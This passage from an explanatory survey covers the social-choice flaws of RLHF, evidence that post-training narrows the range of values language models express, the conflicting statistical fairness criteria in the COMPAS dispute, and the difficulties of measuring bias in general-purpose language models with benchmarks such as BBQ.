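Suppose the developer adds an answer C. The 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60 per cent of the votes against each rival, an average of 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent. B now wins, although A would beat either rival in a straight vote and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This violates Condorcet consistency, the requirement that an option which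 beats every other head-to-head should win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the violation among the known faults of standard RLHF.

Here the violation leads to the better answer, but only because of which options the developer happened to include. It also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent pretend to prefer C to B, the counts become 60 for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

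People's inconsistency can help votes reflect how much they care. In the example, everyone always votes for the answer they prefer, but real people waver when two answers seem about equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that a person picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−sd), where d is how much more the person values A and s is how sharply people choose. (The paper calls s β, but it is unrelated to the penalty above.) With s = 5, the first group picks A only 62 per cent of the time, because they barely prefer it, while the second picks B 99 per cent of the time. B then wins the vote by 62 to 38. A wins only if s is above about 16.

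Noisy votes therefore carry some information about strength of feeling, but not enough to guarantee a good result. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by "distortion", the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers in the worst case. In the example, a model that always gave A would have a ratio of 0.94 / 0.60, or about 1.6. They prove that if each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

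(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

With s = 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method delivers only about 40 per cent of the achievable average.

When the penalty for departing from the original model has no effect, RLHF's distortion is at least about s, roughly twice the minimum. When the penalty matters, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, and its distortion stays at about s/2 in both settings. These results show that a large and representative set of comparisons doesn't guarantee a model that people value highly on average. They are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't predict how a typical chatbot will perform.

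A developer could ask people to rate each answer instead of choosing between two. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to such ratings by least squares, a standard statistical method, would recover the averages, which are 0.60 and 0.94 in the example. But people may use a scale differently, so one person's 0.9 may mean the same as another's 0.6.

Ali and colleagues provide some evidence that ratings still help. They combined their raters' toxicity scores in several ways and trained models on each version. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 for using only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating supplies more training examples, which might explain part of the gain. But averaging, which leaves only one score per answer just as majority voting does, reduced toxicity by 0.229. The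 minority's ratings therefore seem to have contained useful information that the majority vote discarded.

The study is weaker evidence about representation. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, and a model can get lower toxicity scores without coming closer to the raters' values. The raters also included relatively few conservatives and older people.

### What post-training does to the spread of views

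The example suggests that post-training should narrow the range of a model's answers, and early studies found that it did. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from US opinion polls to language models. Sorensen and colleagues report that post-trained versions of GPT-3 and of a model called Jurassic resembled the American public less than versions without post-training.

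Sorensen and colleagues extended the test to more models and to survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they diverge. Google's Gemma 7B was 0.36 from the American public before post-training and 0.52 after it. Its distance from the Japanese public rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The American and Japanese publics were only 0.26 apart, so even the pretrained model was further from either country than the two countries were from each other. The post-trained models also concentrated their answers on fewer options. The one exception to the overall pattern was GPT-3 on a personality test, but they could not confirm that the two versions they compared were the same model before and after post-training.

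*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study with 21 newer models and releases a dataset called Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

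They placed people's choices on two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on self-expression. In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle but spread widely in all directions. When the 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 per cent of people had scores in that corner, even when its edges were set at the models' lowest scores.

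This result probably overstates how badly the models served people, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the Llama answer, and so liked what a model ordinarily produces. It is still strong evidence that the models varied much less than people did.

That lack of variety causes a further problem for training, because raters can choose only from the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, even a fully representative panel of raters can't reveal this difference in preferences.

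On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60 and 53 per cent, and standard training methods became much better at learning preferences they had missed. The models evidently could express the less common values but did not do so by default.

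Agarwal and colleagues used a survey of values instead of raters. The survey covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and for PLURAL they took 100 people from each of 20 countries. Language models turned these people's answers into about 500,000 examples, each containing a request for advice, one reply that the person would probably prefer and one that they would not.

The researchers then trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay staff equal or merit-based bonuses, and compared the results with each country's scores on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). In blind comparisons in India, Brazil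 and Japan, evaluators about 66 per cent of the time judged the trained copy's answers more typical of their country than the original model's.

However, the five copies remained much more alike than the five countries. On a seven-point scale, two countries differed by 0.494 points on average and two copies by 0.089, or 18 per cent as much. A simple classifier could use the training data to identify which of the five countries a person came from 78 per cent of the time, so the data was not the main obstacle. Training on the preferred replies alone kept 23 per cent of the difference between countries, and a second pass through the data raised this to 30 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that post-training compresses the differences between countries.

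The five copies started out identical, so this training added differences between them rather than removing any. The study shows that current methods transfer only part of the variety in the data, but it doesn't measure how much variety Llama lost in its original post-training. The before-and-after comparisons by Sorensen and colleagues address that question more directly, though only for older models.

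### Can a survey measure a model's values?

Much of this evidence treats a model like a person answering a questionnaire, but a model's answers can depend heavily on how the researcher asks. A researcher might read off the probability the model gives each option, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would agree. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these are different quantities and should not be used interchangeably. They also advise researchers to report the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the amount of randomness in sampling, because each can affect the result. If swapping two options changes a model's answer, that answer is poor evidence of a stable value.

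This is a serious objection to studies that rely on multiple-choice questions. Sorensen and colleagues averaged their results over five prompts, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The objection has less force against Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues had the models write ordinary replies to ordinary requests, which is how most people use a chatbot, and repeated the process 20 times for each model. Random instability would have scattered the models' results, but they clustered together. The PLURAL test also used open-ended dilemmas, and human evaluators noticed the same change that appeared in the automated scores.

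Both studies used another AI model to score the open-ended answers, which adds a possible source of error. The scoring model in Community Alignment correctly labelled 80 to 91 per cent of the answers that the researchers had labelled themselves. If its mistakes tended to be in one direction, they could have raised or lowered all 21 models' scores together, and repeating the test would not have revealed this.

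The results also changed with language. The models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. So a model may not have a single set of values. A model tested in English could appear to represent Indian users badly, even though some of them write in Hindi and get answers much closer to their own views.

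## How is fairness defined for decisions about people?

Most definitions of fairness for decisions about people require some statistic to be equal across groups, such as how often a system makes a certain kind of mistake. Researchers have proposed about twenty of these statistics, and a system can satisfy one while violating another. The best-known dispute over which to use concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, used a different statistic to argue that it was not, and both calculations were correct.

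### Counting right and wrong predictions

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on criminal records and a questionnaire that does not ask about race. ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years.

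| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |

The main definitions of group fairness all compare fractions from a table like this. In the formulas, A is a person's group, Y is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the tool flags them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of group 0 that the tool flags.

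*Demographic parity* requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity reflects the moral idea that benefits and burdens should fall on groups in proportion to their size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the approval rates matched. And if one group repays its loans more often, a lender who foresaw every default and approved only those who would repay would violate it.

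Hardt and colleagues propose *equalized odds* instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the formula equalises the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. With y = 1, it equalises the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and therefore also the share it misses, called the false negative rate (FNR) or miss rate. The moral idea is that people who will behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, covers only people who merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but so does a useless one that gives everybody the same answer.

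*Equal predictive value*, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, starts from the prediction:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

Each side is a group's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that turn out to be right. The moral idea is that a flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone who receives it. *Calibration within groups* applies the same idea to every score s:

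P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = s

Calibration requires that if a tool puts some people's risk of reoffending at 70 per cent, then 70 per cent of them reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, are not probabilities, so researchers test them against a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.

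Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes a score for college applicants. If 70 per cent of the men who score 7 graduate but only 60 per cent of the women with that score do, an admissions office has a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score. Fleisher also notes that ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, so some researchers doubt that testing for calibration reveals much.

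A calibrated score can still have different predictive value for different groups, because one group's flagged members may mostly have scores just above the cutoff, while another's mostly have the highest scores.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The Broward County figures give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone | 59% | 35% |
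| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | missed ÷ all who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | correctly flagged ÷ all flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, and among those who did reoffend, it missed white defendants much more often than Black ones. Northpointe relied on predictive value, which was similar for both groups. Chouldechova also found that the scores were approximately calibrated by race.

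These claims are compatible because the two rates are calculated over different groups, and both measure something worth knowing. ProPublica's false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged, which a defendant who isn't going to reoffend would want to know. A judge looking at a flagged defendant would want Northpointe's figure, the share of flagged people who reoffended.

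ProPublica's data had faults, but they don't explain the racial gap in false positives. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

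Unequal error rates can also lead to unequal time in jail. If each flag adds ten days of detention, Black defendants who will not reoffend spend an average of 4.5 extra days in jail, compared with 2.3 for their white counterparts.

### Why the criteria conflict

Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates across groups while keeping predictive value equal. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that links error rates and predictive value to the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends.

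In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people the tool wrongly flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags people it predicts will reoffend in two groups of 1,000. In the first group 50 per cent reoffend, and in the second 20 per cent do. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the tool misses 40 per cent of reoffenders.

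| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2. The difference comes entirely from p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate of reoffending. This ratio is 1 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2. If base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive value and equal miss rates across groups must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

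In Chouldechova's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27 per cent, far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

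- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

They prove that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to p(1 + x − y) = x. If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument holds however the scores are produced, including when a judge estimates risks without a computer.

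The base rates may be misleading because they count arrests rather than crimes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and so arrest more of their residents, even though those residents break the law no more often than anyone else. Equal error rates would not correct this, because the errors are also measured against arrests. Part of the difference in base rates that creates the conflict may therefore come from policing rather than behaviour.

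### Comparing individuals instead of groups

A tool can satisfy a group statistic while treating particular people arbitrarily. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose *individual fairness*, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for person x, and D is the distance between two people's probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80 per cent chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 70 and 90 per cent. The rule prevents a lender from approving unqualified people from only one group, because equally unqualified people in other groups must have the same chance.

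The measure of similarity, d, is hard to choose. Two applicants with the same talent may have different test scores because one went to a worse school. Somebody has to decide whether they count as similar, and much of the disagreement about fairness is over cases like this. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining and justifying d is among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

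Kusner and colleagues compare a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A prediction is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is what the developer can observe about the person, and U is the background factors that group membership does not affect. The notation A←a′ means changing the person's group to a′ and working out what else would change as a result. The moral idea is that nobody should do worse because of a protected attribute, even indirectly.

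Removing race from an insurer's data can make its prices less fair. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone will overcharge that group. If the insurer also uses race, a simple linear model can subtract the group's general taste for red and isolate the part of the preference that predicts accidents.

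Kusner and colleagues suggest that this approach also avoids the conflict between criteria. If group membership causes part of the difference in outcomes, the developer should predict only the part of the outcome that it does not cause. The base rate for that part is the same in every group, so the theorems do not apply.

Counterfactual fairness can require less accurate predictions, however. If nothing else in the causal model influences group membership, the predictions will be statistically independent of it, so every group will receive the same spread of predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) states this consequence in its title. The criterion again rules out a perfect predictor whenever group membership affects the outcome. A lender may accept this if it is willing to bear the cost of past discrimination. But if poverty caused by discrimination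 gives one group more heart disease, a test that ignored the resulting risk would leave some people in that group untreated.

It is also unclear what changing someone's group means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that a developer must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the real one. For example, the developer would have to decide whether a Black applicant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood if they had been white. Some philosophers think that being treated in certain ways is part of what it means to belong to a race. If they are right, nobody can change a person's race while keeping their treatment the same.

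### Are the group criteria necessary for fairness?

If the criteria conflict, fairness may not require all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven criteria and argues that at most one, calibration within groups, is necessary. The argument rests on an imaginary case in which everyone has a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. Each person is assigned at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

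Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as expected, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so it seems perfectly fair. But it violates every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B only because those coins are harder to predict.

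One such case is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness, but it shows less about courts and banks. Hedden acknowledges that the rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence the coins. He also acknowledges that an unequal statistic may still be evidence of unfairness. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics of Hedden accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system but argue that some might be necessary for systems in common use.

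The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes one such argument, by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. By this standard, a face-recognition program would be unfair if it failed on darker-skinned women because its developer collected too few photographs of them. The coin example does not test this view, since room B is not disadvantaged and nobody could predict its coins better.

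Defenders of calibration say it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, but Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that each person belongs to many groups. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with high COMPAS scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. So a judge who trusts the scores because they are calibrated by race will overestimate the risk from high-scoring women. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because anyone could define a group consisting of the people it gets wrong.

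A defender of calibration could require it only for socially important groups, such as those defined by race and sex. This is sensible, but the defender would need a reason for choosing those groups beyond the claim that scores should mean the same thing for everyone. Combinations of these groups also quickly become too small to estimate error rates reliably, as with the face datasets.

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends statistical tests that adapt to each group's size and identify when there is too little data to detect a disparity. Ferrara also warns that equal results can hide unequal treatment. For example, a hiring model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the effects cancel out and demographic parity holds.

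Fleisher's solution is to treat the criteria as evidence. A gap in false positive rates may suggest bias, and equal predictive value may be evidence against it. The criteria can conflict in this way without making fairness impossible. How much weight a gap deserves depends on what people know about the system and its setting. In the coin case, everyone knows why the error rates differ, so the gap is no sign of bias. With COMPAS, the gap is a reason to investigate the data and how the scores are used. Treating the criteria as evidence fits these examples better than treating any one statistic as the definition of fairness, but it gives regulators no simple threshold to enforce.

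Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) use statistics in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as preliminary evidence of unfairness. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. In the worked example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the ratio is 0.375 in both groups.

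So this test would raise a concern about COMPAS but not about the worked example, although both have unequal false positive rates. The concern is only preliminary, because applying one cutoff to groups with different base rates can produce the same pattern.

### Accepting small gaps or changing the decision

Another response is to settle for approximate equality, but this helps only in limited cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a tool can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. In the worked example, raising group 2's base rate from 20 to 22 per cent would raise its false positive rate only from 3.75 to 4.2 per cent. If two groups' base rates differed that little, few people would object to the remaining gap in false positive rates.

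The groups in Broward County differed more. Suppose a tool had COMPAS's overall rates of false positives (32 per cent) and misses (37 per cent) in both racial groups. About 67 per cent of its flags for Black defendants would be correct, and about 56 per cent of those for white defendants. Compared with COMPAS, this tool would remove gaps of 20 points or more in the error rates but widen the gap in predictive value from 4 points to 11. Some people might prefer this tool or a compromise between the two, but they would have to decide how much each kind of inequality matters.

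Ben Green argues that the conflict disappears if reformers look beyond the single decision. In an earlier paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Lily Hu wrote that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness "is mistaking the map for the territory". A court could, for instance, offer people with high scores housing or drug treatment instead of jailing them. The false positive rates would still differ, but a false positive would now mean that someone received help they did not need. Governments could also reduce the inequalities that cause base rates to differ.

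This is a good reason not to make a better-balanced risk score the goal of reform. But the theorems still hold, and it offers limited help to a judge who must decide today whether to release someone. Even if high scores led to services, the tool would miss some people who needed them, and a difference in miss rates between groups would then be the more serious complaint.

### Levelling down

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell object that developers often achieve equality by making some people worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. In the worked example, the tool wrongly flags 75 of the 500 people in group 1 who do not reoffend and 30 of the 800 in group 2. The developer could equalise the false positive rates at 15 per cent by wrongly flagging another 90 people in group 2. The miss rates are already equal, so the tool would satisfy equalized odds. Nobody in group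 1 would benefit, and only half the flags in group 2 would be right.

The method that Hardt and colleagues propose for achieving equalized odds adjusts a finished tool using only its outputs and each person's group, so it adds no new information about anyone. If the tool predicts one group better than another, the method may have to discard some of that accuracy to make the error rates match. In a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel goes further and argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect.

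Defenders of equal error rates can reply that the requirement does not force developers to make a tool less accurate for the group it serves best. Hardt and colleagues point out that it gives developers a reason to collect better data, because under the requirement, inaccuracy for one group limits the tool's performance for everyone. The companies in the *Gender Shades* audit reduced their errors on darker-skinned women by improving their programs rather than by making them worse for men.

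Some losses are also unavoidable. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, offering more of them to one group means offering fewer to another. People sometimes accept a burden because everyone shares it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where every passenger's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers pose less risk.

These replies work for shared burdens and scarce jobs, but not for the 90 extra people in group 2, who might be jailed with no benefit to anyone in group 1. A developer could avoid this by reducing the error rate of the worst-served group as far as possible and refusing any change that harms one group without benefiting another. The error rates might still be unequal, in which case a test that required strict equality would reject the developer's tool and accept the one that wrongly flagged 90 more people.

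## Can fairness be measured in general-purpose language models?

Researchers can measure whether a language model treats groups fairly in a particular task, such as screening applications for one kind of job, but they can't yet give it a fairness score that holds across all its uses. Group fairness statistics compare rates of decisions and errors, so they require a list of people, a decision about each one and often a later outcome. A chatbot that drafts a speech or explains a tax form produces none of these. Results from alternative tests depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and many of these tests give a model higher scores for treating groups the same even where it should distinguish between them.

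### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose large language model (LLM) cannot satisfy even one serious definition of fairness across all its uses. This claim is stronger than the theorems about COMPAS, which show only that several definitions conflict.

Anthis and colleagues start with unawareness, the idea that a system is fair if it never receives the protected attribute. When married couples found that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not consider gender. Developers cannot remove gender or nationality from a vast body of text the way a lender can delete a column from a table. In one imagined sentence, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without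 the country, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts.

This part of the argument is convincing, but unawareness was already a weak standard. In the earlier example of drivers who like red cars, removing race from an insurer's data made its prices less fair.

Anthis and colleagues then consider how many populations and uses one model serves. They cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair for every population. For example, suppose a model approves one kind of applicant and rejects another. It violates demographic parity in a town where everyone in one group is the first kind and everyone in the other group is the second, because it approves all of one group and none of the other. A court can avoid this problem by checking its risk tool on defendants in its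 own county, but a language model has no single population to check it on.

Different uses also place different requirements on the same model. A lender may want it to ignore gender, while a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. Removing all information about gender would make the model worse at medicine. For each task, individual fairness would require a measure of similarity, and counterfactual fairness would require a causal model.

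Finally, Anthis and colleagues, drawing on Dwork and Ilvento, point out that a system made of fair models can still be unfair. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen CVs and another to screen interviews, and each passes 50 of every 100 applicants from each group. In group 1, the same 50 people pass both models, but in group 2 only 25 people pass both. Each model satisfies demographic parity, yet applicants from group 1 are twice as likely to get through. Many AI products combine models in this way, such as a chatbot that passes a user's request to a separate image generator.

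Much of this shows difficulty rather than impossibility. The point about populations applies equally to a simple credit formula, which cannot be fair in every conceivable town but might be fair in the towns that exist. The point about chains means that an auditor has to test the whole chain, which is often possible. The remaining obstacle is that there are too many contexts for anyone to check. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions might avoid the problems, and that nobody has established how far a model could partly satisfy the existing ones. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a general certificate of fairness, but a hospital can still check the model it uses to sort referrals.

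Their own proposals fit this reading. They want developers to publish information about how people use their models, so that outsiders can test the models on realistic requests. They also recommend tests for specific uses and harms, designed with the people affected. They suggest that AI systems could simulate users and grade answers, because people cannot write such tests for every use, though an AI grader might share the blind spots of the model it grades.

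### How researchers test for bias

The most common tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A well-known one is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering). In one question, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model has to say who was unable to understand the discussion. The right answer is that there is not enough information. Other versions add a fact that settles the question, to test whether the model bases its answer on the evidence or the stereotype.

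Other tests change only a person's name or stated identity and compare the results. DiscrimEval, for instance, asks for yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and varies the person's age, gender and race. Older models already did well on tests like these. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98 per cent of BBQ's ambiguous questions and showed little difference between groups on 70 decision questions.

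Most people use chatbots for their own tasks, such as writing a CV, rather than to judge other people. OpenAI therefore studied fairness to the user, which it calls first-person fairness. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They compared names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, using six models and millions of conversations. Another language model judged whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as by advising Mary to be a nurse and John to be a doctor. Because replies vary at random, the researchers subtracted the cases in which the replies reversed the stereotype.

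"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" compared replies to the same prompts from users with male and female names. It found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs, and no significant difference in the quality of replies. The rate of stereotypes depended on the task. When users asked for a story, it was above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, while every other model stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Across four models, bias was 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning than after it, which suggests that post-training reduces this kind of bias.

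The study is unusually realistic, but it has limitations. The AI judge's ratings matched human ratings closely on gender but less closely on race. A name also reveals only part of a person's identity, so the method misses any bias triggered by how people write or what they ask about. And because the conversations are private, outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data.

### Do the benchmarks measure bias?

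Social scientists check whether a test measures what it claims to (construct validity) partly by comparing it with other tests. Two tests of the same concept should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The team included Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who advocate using construct validity to assess AI.

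BBQ did badly as a test of bias, because its ranking of models by accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and fails to detect that the passage gives no answer. In another benchmark, models predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and the scoring penalises predictions that differ between groups. A model with more accurate information about real inequality may score worse on it.

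A benchmark's design also affected model rankings more than its subject did. Models ranked more similarly on the gender and race questions within one benchmark than on the gender questions from two different benchmarks. This might mean that "gender bias" is several different things, in which case weak agreement between two tests would not show that either is faulty. General ability could also explain some of the overlap with reasoning. BBQ has a separate bias score, so the accuracy result does not discredit the whole benchmark. But Desai and colleagues found that companies releasing a model often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, and on this evidence it is a weak measure of bias.

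### How much the wording matters

Formatting changes that have nothing to do with fairness can alter a model's fairness score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, a benchmark that checks whether a model notices relevant differences between groups. They presented the answer choices in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullets, or not at all, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning, for a total of 22 formats.

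They ran each format five times. For each model and question category, they calculated how much of the variance in scores came from the format and how much came from random variation between runs.

| Score | Median share due to format | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias, with a fact that settles the question | 55% | 39–73% |
| BBQ bias, without such a fact | 61% | 37–82% |
| Noticing relevant differences | 90% | 80–96% |
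| Noticing them only where relevant | 85% | 72–93% |

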